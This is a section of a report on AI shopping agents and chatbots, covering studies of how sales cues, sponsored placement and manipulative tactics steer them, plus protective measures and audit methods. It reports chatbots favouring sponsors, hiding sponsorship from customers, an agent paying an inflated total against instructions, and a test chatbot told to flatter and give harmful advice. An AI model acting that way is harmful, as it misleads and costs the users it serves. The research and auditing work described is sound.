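The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released several generations since. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models in a simulated shop. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners, but it consistently went ahead with the purchase when the shop inflated the checkout total by 20%, even when instructed to check the total and stop if it was wrong.

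The most recent results come from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It used nine imitation marketplaces and 52 shopping requests, each with exactly one best match. Every marketplace had a neutral version and one with eight kinds of steering, such as sponsored placement, scarcity notices and fees disclosed late. All the information was true, and the agent could find every relevant fact before paying.

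Across five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3), agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces but 17.3% with steering. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, fell from 91.0% to 53.8% when set to reason only briefly.

Li and colleagues also tested each kind of steering separately on GPT-5.6 Sol in a general shop, where it made all 60 purchases correctly without steering. Product position had far more effect than notices. The model made 59 correct purchases with true scarcity and popularity notices, but only 38 with sponsored products near the top of the results.

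More capable models did better here. In the general shop with all eight kinds of steering, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the right product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 51.7% of the time with brief reasoning and 90.0% with long reasoning. The requests here were exact, which may explain why the results differ from those in *DECEPTICON*. An agent asked for the cheapest laptop above a certain battery life can use extra reasoning to check more laptops, but one asked for the best air fryer may use it to look for meaning in an advertisement.

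Even with long reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed under steering in a much larger shop, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages. It bought the right product 90% of the time without steering. When steered, it stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and never bought the right product.

### Why a model with no appetite responds to a timer

The model may have learned to associate sales language with buying from the advertisements, product pages and reviews in its training text, where phrases such as "selling fast" appear beside things people bought. A model trained to predict such text could favour the product next to the phrase even if it has no desires. Cherep and colleagues also suspect training is the cause, because agents respond in the same direction as people but don't share the mental limits that usually explain human biases. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, which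 would require training otherwise identical models with and without sales language.

A model may also treat the cue as evidence about the product. In one *DECEPTICON* task, a pop-up urged the agent to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With little room to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and later bought a different air fryer. When it had much more room, it closed the pop-up again but then reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B. In another case, two air fryers cost $882.90 each, and the agent preferred the one with a higher previous price. The idea that models treat cues as evidence fits the ABxLab results, since weak evidence should matter most when products are tied on stronger evidence.

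Other errors look like shortcuts. Tang and colleagues argue that training rewards agents for completing tasks and rarely penalises unsafe ways of doing so. An agent can complete an order without taking the extra steps needed to remove a donation from the cart. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have failed in the large shop because it stopped searching too early. Li and colleagues had it write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough. It then bought the right product 80% of the time, up from 0%.

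Agents' use of shortcuts explains why they buy unwanted extras better than it explains why timers affect them. Shortcuts can even protect the user from timers, because ignoring a timer is usually the quickest way to finish. A timer is more likely to affect an agent that has to choose between similar products and treats the timer as a reason to prefer one.

The models' written reasoning is limited evidence for any of these explanations because it may not reflect what caused a choice. Operator's accounts of its choices are even weaker evidence, because Tang and colleagues had to ask for them after each task.

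### Information and pressure

Whether an agent is wrong to respond to a cue depends partly on the information in the cue. A genuine two-for-one offer lowers the price per item, which matters if the user can use both. If Wirecutter's reviewers really did prefer a particular kettle, their preference is useful information too. A true notice that three kettles are left can help a user decide whether to buy today or next week, but it isn't evidence of how well the kettle works.

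An agent told to buy immediately will usually finish within minutes, so even a true one-hour deadline gives it no reason to prefer one kettle to another. The words "Buy now!" contain no information. When the one-hour notice shifted choices between tied products in ABxLab, the agents were either responding to pressure or guessing that scarce products are better.

The Wirecutter result is harder to judge. The researchers placed that claim on products at random, and the agents could not check it. Agents that believed it misjudged the source more than they reasoned badly, and a person who trusted the shop could have made the same mistake.

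*CAVEAT* tested GPT-5.6 Sol with exact requests and true notices about scarcity and popularity. The notices reduced its correct purchases by one in 60. A recent model with clear instructions may be almost unaffected by this kind of pressure, at least in a shop of moderate size.

### Whether an agent can buy on impulse

Agents sometimes give a purchase too little thought, but nothing in these experiments points to the sudden urge that makes a purchase impulsive.

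Agents' errors also respond to different remedies than people's do. A person's urge to buy often fades overnight, but an agent shown the same page the next morning will probably make much the same choice. Warning the agent about the trick helps more than waiting. In *DECEPTICON*, urgency messages worked less than a fifth as often once a second model flagged the dark patterns. A person who learns that a timer is fake may still feel hurried.

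The user's stated preferences can have a similar effect. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their influence. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations followed them almost every time, even if the recommended product cost more or had a lower rating.

An agent's mistake is therefore misplaced trust, a poor search or a failure to correct something, depending on the case, and "impulse" is the wrong word for it. An agent has no urge that a shop can exploit with a timer. But if the timer influences the agent, the user may still pay for something they would reject on reflection, and the shop still profits.

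### What the buyer does not see

When an agent shops for someone, that person doesn't see the countdown timer. This keeps them from feeling hurried, but it also hides what influenced the choice. Someone who buys a coat during a countdown can at least suspect later that the timer rushed them. With an agent's purchase, the person approving it may see only the coat, the total and the card, as on ChatGPT Wallet's review screen. They may not see the notice that led the agent to choose that coat, or the coats it passed over.

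Unwanted extras should be easier to catch on such a screen than steering toward a pricier product. A $3.99 greeting card appears as a separate line in the order, while a more expensive coat just looks like the one the agent chose.

Approval also helps only if the person examines what they are approving. In Tang and colleagues' study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided those 11 at least 90% of the time. They avoided the five they had to judge themselves between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the design, so most of the failures came from those five.

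Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent looked. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One explained that "the AI agent clicked one for me" and that they had not seen the others. Several supervisors missed sales messages on products that Operator had not selected.

An agent can also change the user's priorities without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues asked for products with two equally important qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and varied which quality came first. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that was best on the first quality, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The user would receive a light laptop and might never learn that a slightly heavier one lasted much longer.

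Sellers could also learn to influence agents more efficiently than they influence people. Shoppers differ, but many may use the same model, and Cherep and colleagues found models' responses more predictable than people's. A shop could test hundreds of product descriptions on that model overnight, then show the most effective one to every shopping agent that uses it. Courts or lawmakers would then have to decide who pays for the unwanted purchases.

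Delegation does not remove the person's own urges either. The man who overspends at night could see the $60 coat at 11:30 p.m. and tell an agent to buy it, and the agent could complete the order in less time than he would take to find his card.

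## Delays, comparisons and warnings that help buyers resist

A shopping agent could hold an 11:30 p.m. order for a $60 coat until morning, list the alternatives before recommending one, or warn its user that a shop's assistant is pushing a product. Some evidence supports each method, but most of it comes from studies of gambling, of AI models' answers, or of conversations in which nobody spent money.

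### Limits set in advance

A commitment device is an arrangement people make in advance to restrict their own later choices, such as leaving a bank card at home before a night out. The earlier model of present bias explains why people would want one. In the jacket example, the jacket is worth 30 and the bill is 40, but both come later, so they count as 21 and 28 when discounted by 0.7. If the thrill of ordering is worth 8, the sum at the moment of ordering is 8 + 21 − 28 = 1, and the shopper buys. A day earlier, the thrill is also in the future and counts as 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The sum is then 5.6 + 21 − 28 = −1.4, so a shopper who expects the urge would want to block the purchase.

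A waiting period gives the thrill time to fade without forbidding the purchase. If the thrill has gone after two days, the sum is 21 − 28 = −7 and the shopper drops the jacket. Someone who values the jacket at 50 still buys it (35 − 28 = 7). But waiting also takes effort, because the shopper has to come back and confirm. If that effort counts as 4, a jacket worth 42 comes to 29.4 − 28 − 4 = −2.6, and the shopper misses a purchase that was worth making. The wait also doesn't help if confirming the order brings back the same thrill.

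Banks' gambling blocks provide field evidence on commitment devices. Once a customer switches on the block, the bank refuses card payments to gambling companies. According to Monzo's *Gambling block*, the British bank asks customers to choose a "cooldown" of between two days and a year when they switch it on. Anyone who later wants to gamble has to wait that long first.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling bank transaction analysis, Part 1* (2021) examined Monzo's records up to November 2019. Of 353 gamblers, 160 gambled in the week before they first switched on the bank's gambling block, and 14 gambled in the week after. The report gives these as 58% and 5%, which do not match its counts. Average gambling deposits fell from £22.90 a day to £1.00.

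Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway. The same people had deposited an average of £6.90 a day over the whole period, so many seem to have switched on the block after an unusually expensive week. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just resolved to stop may gamble less even without a block. Users could also have gambled from an account at another bank. Cash withdrawals rose only slightly, from £4.20 to £5.00 a day, but the Behavioural Insights Team cites other research in which 15 to 35% of users got around their block.

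Among gamblers who had used the block, 36% lifted it at least once, and 43% of the heavier gamblers did. Monzo has since worked with GamCare, a charity that helps people with gambling problems, to offer longer cooldowns. The average cooldown customers chose rose from three months to ten, according to GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone*. Many people who want a block evidently want one that is hard to undo.

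A spending limit is milder than a full block. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023), 6,049 British gamblers made hypothetical choices in an imitation banking app that offered either a block alone or a block and a monthly limit. Adding the limit raised the share who used either tool by 6 to 11 percentage points. People set an average limit of £123 when the field was blank and about £91 when the app suggested £30. However, there were signs that the people at greatest risk chose a limit instead of the full block they would otherwise have chosen.

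Messages about a bank's blocks and limits did little to get real customers to use them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had each spent at least £150 on gambling within 30 days. Two groups got different messages about these tools, and a third got none. Although 64% opened the message, only 1.1% of one group and 0.8% of the other set up a block or limit, compared with 1.0% of those who got no message. Gambling deposits did not fall significantly over the next 11 weeks.

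The report's main explanation is that customers could not set everything up in the app without contacting staff. An AI agent could remove that obstacle by setting a limit as soon as its user asked for one. But the limit might still do little good, since the Behavioural Insights Team notes that systematic reviews have not found strong evidence that deposit limits alone reduce gambling harm.

Blair, Brozena and colleagues (2022), in *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health*, propose similar tools for shopping, mainly for people whose bipolar disorder leads to spending sprees. A shop could keep expensive items in the basket for 24 or 48 hours before accepting payment. Users could also restrict purchases in advance by price, keyword or time of day. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, call such measures "saving me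 from myself". Neither paper tests them. Unlike a legal cooling-off period, a waiting period like this would come before the sale, so the buyer would have nothing to return.

The gambling results may not carry over to shopping. Banks can recognise gambling companies from a code attached to the payment, so a customer who wants to stop gambling can block them all, but hardly anyone wants to stop buying clothes altogether. An AI agent could apply a more specific rule, such as holding any order for a coat over $150 unless the user had saved it a week earlier. But the agent can hold only the orders placed through it, while a bank's block covers every shop where the customer uses that card.

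### Asking for a table first

Comparing options helps protect buyers against steering. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sponsored flight to Mumbai and also tested four sentences that a customer could add to the request, each at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. The table shows how often the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight.

| Added to the customer's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
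|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table worked best, but that prompt also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone cut the open models' rate of recommending the sponsored flight to 2.4%, so the table may have added little for them. It seems to have helped GPT-4o more. GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time when told only to pick the cheapest, but never after making a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the price instruction.

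Asking the model to act as an "independent" adviser was the weakest method. Google's small model Gemma 4 E4B recommended the sponsored flight 46% of the time in that role, compared with 45% without it. A shopper who asks an assistant to be on their side may therefore get the same recommendation in a friendlier tone. A specific rule is safer because the shopper can check whether the assistant followed it.

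These percentages measure models' answers, not people's purchases. They also come from an easy case, with two similar flights at very different prices. "Cheapest acceptable" is a poor rule for buying a winter coat, because the buyer may care more about warmth than price. A table would still help by making the assistant give the same facts about every coat. In the bookshop experiments, models attached caveats mainly to unsponsored books, and a column for drawbacks would make that imbalance easier to notice.

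Maier and colleagues argue that teaching people to ask for a comparison table would be far cheaper than retraining every commercial assistant. But people have to remember to ask, and someone with a strong urge to buy may not want a comparison. A personal agent could send the request automatically every time.

A comparison table does less against inducement, because it can help a shopper choose the best of five jackets without helping them decide whether they need one. An agent could add a row for buying nothing, showing the money saved and the jackets the user already owns, though none of the experiments tried this. Maier and colleagues also doubt that comparison would protect the people to whom models recommended payday loans, because someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around.

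### Warnings during the conversation

A separate program can watch the conversation and warn the user about manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built one that appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. When it detects manipulation, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks a question about what the chatbot just wrote.

The researchers had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation about social media, both with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They told the chatbot to use each of five tactics once per task: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming to have human memories, slipping in a topic nobody had raised, and giving harmful advice. After each tactic, the participant had to accept or reject the chatbot's recommendation.

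One group got no help. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups got the barking-dog alerts, and one of them had to type a reply to each alert before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steered advice |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
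| Alerts during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect compared with no help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the written reply to make the alerts more effective, but found no sign that it did. It may not have made them less effective either, because the difference between 53.7% and 63.0% could be due to chance in groups of this size.

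The alerts did not make people better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who got dismissible alerts flagged such messages about as rarely as those with no help, and afterwards they did not report noticing more manipulation. They may have taken the alert as a reason to hesitate without deciding that the chatbot was manipulating them. "Sponsored" labels barely changed choices in the bookshop experiments, perhaps partly because a label does not prompt readers to reconsider. The tasks in the alert and bookshop experiments were too different for a direct comparison.

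In the task most like a purchase, people chose between two real hotels in Paris, and the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the group without help chose it, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible alerts, or about 15 people against four. But nobody paid for a room, and most of the other choices had nothing to do with buying. The result shows that a warning can weaken a chatbot's steering in a conversation, but not that it would stop someone from making a purchase.

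It is also unclear how well the alerts separated good advice from bad. In the group with dismissible alerts, the dog should have barked at ten messages per person. On average it missed 1.3 of these and barked at 4.1 others, so about a third of its barks were at messages not meant to be manipulative. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions. If the barking made people more suspicious of everything, they may have rejected some good advice too.

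### An expensive jacket at 11:40 p.m.

Suppose a woman who has never set a limit for her buying agent sees a $420 jacket late at night and tells the agent to order it. The late hour makes an impulse purchase more likely, but she may have been looking for a jacket like this for a month, and her request is the agent's best evidence of what she wants.

A protective agent could show a shopper about to buy a jacket the full price, the return terms and two similar jackets, then offer to hold the order until morning. Buying now should be as easy as waiting. If she chooses to buy, the agent should place the order, because refusing would put a guess about her state of mind ahead of her decision.

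Suppose that on Sunday she had told the agent to wait until nine the next morning before buying any clothing over $150, and to wait two days before loosening this rule, much like Monzo's cooldown. The agent saves the jacket in her size, tells her it will ask again at nine, and does not pay. If she types "forget the rule", it accepts the change but keeps the rule in force until Saturday night. At nine on Friday it asks once, in neutral words, whether she still wants the jacket, and it buys nothing if she doesn't answer.

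She has already told the agent which of her judgements should prevail, so it does not have to work out whether she is tired, lonely or simply decisive. The rule will still sometimes be wrong. If she makes ten such requests a year and still wants six of the jackets in the morning, the rule stops four purchases and saves her $1,680. But if one of the six she wants sells out overnight, she loses it. She could accept that risk, or exempt in advance anything she had saved at least a week earlier.

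She can also open the shop's website and pay with her own card. The rule then only slows her down, unless her bank enforces it too. That may be enough on many nights, but it won't stop somebody determined to buy.

### The case for a protective agent

A shop's AI assistant can answer a shopper's every objection without tiring. An agent of the shopper's own would give them some help. Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Algorithmic Consumers*, anticipated software that shops on people's behalf and weighed its benefits against new harms. Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Can Consumers Roar Back?*, describes a future in which such software finds low prices and suitable products, and "dark patterns would pose no harm". The tests of buying agents do not support that yet, since many agents left unwanted extras in the basket and some did worse than people.

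The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader case for what he calls choice engines, AI systems that help people choose. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that people often lack information or have biases that lead them to impose costs, which he calls internalities, on their future selves. In the jacket example, the internality is the part of next month's bill that the shopper ignores tonight. A choice engine could point it out and still let the shopper buy. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) adds that people care about different things, which is a reason to leave them considerable freedom. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can correct biases while respecting people's autonomy and dignity.

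This case is strongest when the user has asked for restraint. The man who requested a limit on his account got a discount offer instead. An agent that enforced the limit would be following his instructions, and he could not easily enforce it himself at 11:30 p.m.

### Objections to protective agents

The charge of paternalism is weak when the user chose the limit, but stronger when the agent decides for itself when to intervene. Even mild, well-meant help can be unwelcome. In a longer paper on choice engines, Sunstein (2024) notes that some people would pay not to receive home energy reports that are meant to save them money. Asking people to stop and think can also be an imposition. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein (2017) points out that people often do not want to choose, and that making them do so overrides that wish. A user who delegates the weekly shop could fairly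 object to having to justify each item.

Agents that advise well also raise a deeper worry. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, contends that the choice engine's "greatest danger is that it works". One traditional defence of free choice is that people know their own interests best. If an agent knows better, that defence weakens, even though the user can still ignore the advice. For shopping, this seems a reason to have agents follow limits that users set and can change, rather than limits that agents infer, but it is a poor reason to withhold a limit that a user has asked for.

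Restraint can also take away pleasure. If the thrill of ordering the jacket is worth 12 instead of 8, the purchase is worth making even without present bias (12 + 30 − 40 = 2). An agent that compared only the jacket's value (30) with its price (40) would count this as a mistake. Some people enjoy the search and the surprise as much as the product, and others like spending a little foolishly on a holiday. Letting buyers spend a monthly allowance on unplanned purchases without questions from the agent would protect some of this pleasure and cap its cost.

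A protective agent can also make mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another paper on choice engines, warns that these engines might show behavioural biases themselves. The watchdog's false alarms are a mild example. It would be worse if a user stopped checking prices because the agent had raised no alarm, much as people supervising a buying agent tended to look only where the agent looked.

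The agent's owner might also abuse that trust. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor that can change people's decisions without making them better at noticing manipulation could itself steer them. It must also read every message, and could learn which users are easiest to influence. The researchers recommend running the monitor on the user's own device and having outsiders audit it.

The last objection is that companies that earn commission have little reason to help buyers resist. A subscription service could sell that help, but only to customers who value it. In the imitation banking app, about three in four participants said they would like their bank to offer spending limits. At Danske Bank, about one in a hundred set up a block or limit. The gap is partly because survey answers differ from real behaviour and partly because setting a limit takes effort, but it would discourage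 any company hoping to profit from helping buyers resist.

British banks offer these tools anyway. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, about 19 financial firms let customers block gambling payments, and four of these also offer spending limits. Rules require these firms to consider the needs of vulnerable customers. A legal duty of loyalty to the user could put similar pressure on the companies behind shopping agents. Without such a duty, a company could still market these tools to people when they sign up, as long as they sign up when they are calm and not when they are tempted to buy something.

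## Auditing a shopping agent

An audit is a structured test of how a deployed system behaves. An audit of a shopping agent has to measure steering, inducement and regret separately, because a single sales figure can combine all three. For example, a shop might randomly give half of 2,000 visitors an assistant that promotes one of its jackets.

| Per 1,000 visitors | No assistant | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
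| Bought the sponsored jacket | 20 | 78 |
| Bought another jacket | 80 | 52 |
| Bought any jacket | 100 | 130 |
| Regretted the purchase a month later | 10 | 28 |

The assistant adds 58 sales of the sponsored jacket. On net, 28 come from people who would have bought another jacket (steering) and 30 from people who would have bought nothing (inducement). An auditor who counted only sponsored sales could not tell steering from inducement. The assistant also causes 18 more regretted purchases, which an auditor can find only by following up with the customers a month later.

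### Testing the product that consumers use

Outsiders can ask a chatbot the questions that shoppers ask and record its answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this in September 2026 with ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They took 117 general questions about physical products from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and kept the original spelling. Their software put each question to each service three times, usually about two hours apart, using Dutch internet addresses and without logging in. Google often showed no overview, so the researchers could analyse one for only 134 of 351 searches.

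In answers that made a recommendation, ChatGPT stated a pick in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. This firmer tone is not evidence of steering, because the researchers could not compare the same service with and without a sponsor.

The answers also changed a lot from one attempt to the next. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of products two answers shared by the total number of distinct products across the two. If two answers name four jackets each and have two in common, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average overlap between repeated answers was 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A brand missing from one answer may well appear in the next, so an auditor can learn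 little about favouritism by asking once.

Many researchers test a model through its API, the connection developers use to send it requests from their own software. This is cheaper and gives them more control, but the results may not apply to the consumer product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the same questions to the chatbot and the API, sending each one to the API within a third of a second of the chatbot's answer. On average, the websites cited by the two overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

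Some of that difference is ordinary variation. When the researchers asked the consumer version the same question twice, the cited websites overlapped by only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The overlap between the consumer and developer versions was about half as large. The models may also have differed, since ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model they are using. The comparison covers the websites cited, not the products recommended.

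The gap is much smaller on standard tests of AI models. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put identical questions to the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding system prompts that people had published online, or changing the developer settings, did not reliably close the gap. None of the nine tests involved shopping. A gap of three or four points would barely affect a result as large as the bookshop experiment's, but it could hide or falsely suggest a slight preference for sponsors.

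Outsiders could test for steering in ChatGPT by tracking how often it recommends brands before and after they begin advertising. If those recommendations increased while recommendations of similar brands that did not advertise stayed level, payment would be a plausible cause. Because ChatGPT's answers vary so much, the auditors would have to repeat each question many times.

Outsiders can observe behavior closer to the purchase when volunteers share their browsing records. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with five assistants to their visits to twenty large retailers. They looked at answers that named a specific product at a retailer the person had not visited in the past week. Of these answers, 2.07% were followed by a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% on similar days in earlier weeks. People who had already decided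 to buy something may account for part of the increase.

Of the visits that followed a recommendation, 89% showed no sign of a link from the assistant, and more than half followed a web search. A retailer that counted only clicks from ChatGPT would therefore miss most of these visits. Iannelli and Ai could not see purchases, and they note that they would need the shops' order data to do so.

### Three errors in repeating the flight study

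Auditors often collect thousands of answers and use another AI model, called a judge, to classify them. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because the software still runs and produces a believable percentage. Maier and colleagues found three such mistakes in their first attempt to repeat the experiment with the sponsored flight to Mumbai.

First, they limited the judge's replies to 64 tokens. One judge used all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, and the software recorded those answers as unclear. The models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7% of the time, whereas the original study suggested a rate of about 65%.

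The second error affected models that put their answer to the customer in the field normally used for reasoning. The software looked in the usual answer field and saved a blank. The judge never saw these answers, so the models seemed to interrupt customers less often than they actually did.

In the third case, the judge read the model's reasoning along with its reply to the customer. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge took this as disclosure, although the customer would never have seen it. The models seemed to conceal the sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the original study.

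An auditor who made only the first error would have concluded that the models did not favour sponsors, and one who made only the third would have praised the models for their openness. Maier and colleagues noticed the problems because they could compare their results with published ones. The first auditor of a new shopping agent would have no published results to use.

The measured rate also depends on which model judges the answers. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 answers, and the share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%. With all three judges, the rate fell below 2% when the customer asked for a neutral table first. Auditors can therefore trust a large difference between two conditions more than either percentage alone. They can also test the judge on answers whose correct classification they already know, including a few blank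 ones, and publish all the answers so that others can reclassify them.

### Putting a price on a sales cue

Auditors can measure how strongly a sales cue affects a buying agent by finding out how much more the agent will pay because of it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) developed this method, price-equivalent auditing, in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, add one sentence to the first product's description, and ask the model which one it recommends. They then raise that product's price in steps until the model picks it only half the time.

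If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue when it costs g per cent more than the other, then the price-equivalent is

PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

In one trial, two pairs of headphones cost $129.99 each, and one description ends "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with this sentence in all 144 trials across six pairs of headphones. To estimate the price increase at which the model would pick that product half the time, the researchers tested eight increases between 0 and 26% and drew a straight line between the two results on either side of 50%. For example, if the model picked the product 53% of the time at a 12% increase and 33% of the time at an 18% increase, the line would cross 50% at 12 + 6 × (53 − 50) ÷ (53 − 33) = 12.9%. The 53% and 33% are illustrative, but 12.9% was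 the actual result for this sentence, or about $17 on $130 headphones.

The method distinguishes between cues that look equally strong when prices are equal. In six of the headphone tests, GPT-4o picked the product with the cue at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the cues' price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $28 on the same headphones. "Only a few left in stock" had the lowest price-equivalent, and a sentence stating that each unit had a printed serial number was worth 2.0%. Either was enough to decide the choice at equal prices, but for this model the scarcity notice was worth no more than an irrelevant detail.

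Ranking cues by how often an agent chooses the product they describe can put them in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over headphones described with the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time. But it would pay 22.3% more for them.

A high price-equivalent can also mean that an agent is not very sensitive to price. In a simple version of the model, the price-equivalent is the cue's pull divided by the agent's price sensitivity. If a cue has a pull of 2 and each extra 1% on the price counts 0.2 against the product, the price-equivalent is 10%. If each extra 1% counts only 0.1 against it, the price-equivalent is 20%. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products with cues at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices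 differed by 10%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also test each agent without a cue.

Auditors need to take the same care with the order of the products. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the first product about 97% of the time. If auditors list the product with the cue first in half the trials, such a model will choose it about half the time and appear to weigh the two products evenly.

The percentages are rough. Buecheler and colleagues used only six product pairs in each of two categories, headphones and coffee machines. Results for the "10,000 customers" sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the headphone product pairs. Rewording the request moved the figures for strong cues by up to about eight points. Most of the models were also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

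The model had to choose one of the two products, so price-equivalents measure steering between products, not inducement to buy. An auditor could add "buy neither" as a third option, then compare the prices at which the agent stops buying with and without the cue. The auditor also has to control the prices the agent sees. That is easy in a test shop, but an outsider cannot change the prices of products ChatGPT finds at real retailers.

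### Randomised tests inside the company

Only a company can randomly choose which of its ordinary customers get an assistant and then see what they order and return. In practice, this is the only direct way to measure the extra purchases an assistant causes.

The largest published test of this kind is by a seller. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales assistant made by the author's own company, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to no assistant or, on some sites, to human staff. Compared with no assistant, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, after refunds and cancellations. Because this figure covers everyone assigned to each group, including the 92% of Javo's group who never sent a message, it avoids the selection problem in Amazon's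 and Walmart's figures.

Caution is warranted partly because Tannenbaum claims no independent statistical review and did not register the study with an outside body. Javo also brought in 10.0% more revenue per visitor than no assistant and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 assistant. If both figures are right, revenue was about 6% lower with the GPT-5.2 assistant than with no assistant (1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94), which the paper does not discuss. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be zero, but an outside auditor would want to look at the data.

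Customers with access to Javo returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% for those without an assistant. This is reassuring, but the overall return rate can change little even if customers return many of the extra orders. Suppose a shop normally has 1,000 orders and 41 returns, and an assistant adds 80 orders. Tannenbaum's test allowed the return rate to rise by up to half a percentage point, in this case to 4.6%, or about 50 returns from 1,080 orders. If the original 1,000 orders still produced 41 returns, about nine of the 80 extra orders could be returned, or 11%. The assistant could therefore pass even if customers returned the extra purchases more than two and a half times as often as the others.

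Human auditors also read 5,000 of the conversations. They found false scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity claims in 0.01% of Javo's messages. Their checklist also included "pressure after refusal", such as a third offer to someone who has said they are just browsing. This item is probably the most relevant to impulse buying, because an assistant can pressure a customer without saying anything false. The paper gives no separate figure for it.

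### How many sessions a test needs

Small effects require much larger tests than big ones. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, auditors can estimate the number of people or sessions they need in each group with a standard formula:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the common choice of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (80% power).

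In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about 22% of people chose a sponsored book with the search engine, 27% with a chat model that listed sponsored books first without being told to persuade, and 61% with a chat model told to persuade. To detect a rise from 22% to 27%, a new test would need 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.1971) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,160 sessions per group. Detecting a rise from 22% to 61% would take only 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.2379) ÷ 0.39² ≈ 21.1, or 22 sessions per group. The bookshop experiment had about 400 people per group, enough to establish the large effect but not the small one.

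| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Sponsored choices rise from 22% to 61% | 22 sessions |
| Sponsored choices rise from 22% to 27% | 1,160 sessions |
| Orders returned rise from 4.0% to 4.5% | 25,500 orders |
| Visitors who buy rise from 2.2% to 2.4% | 88,000 visitors |

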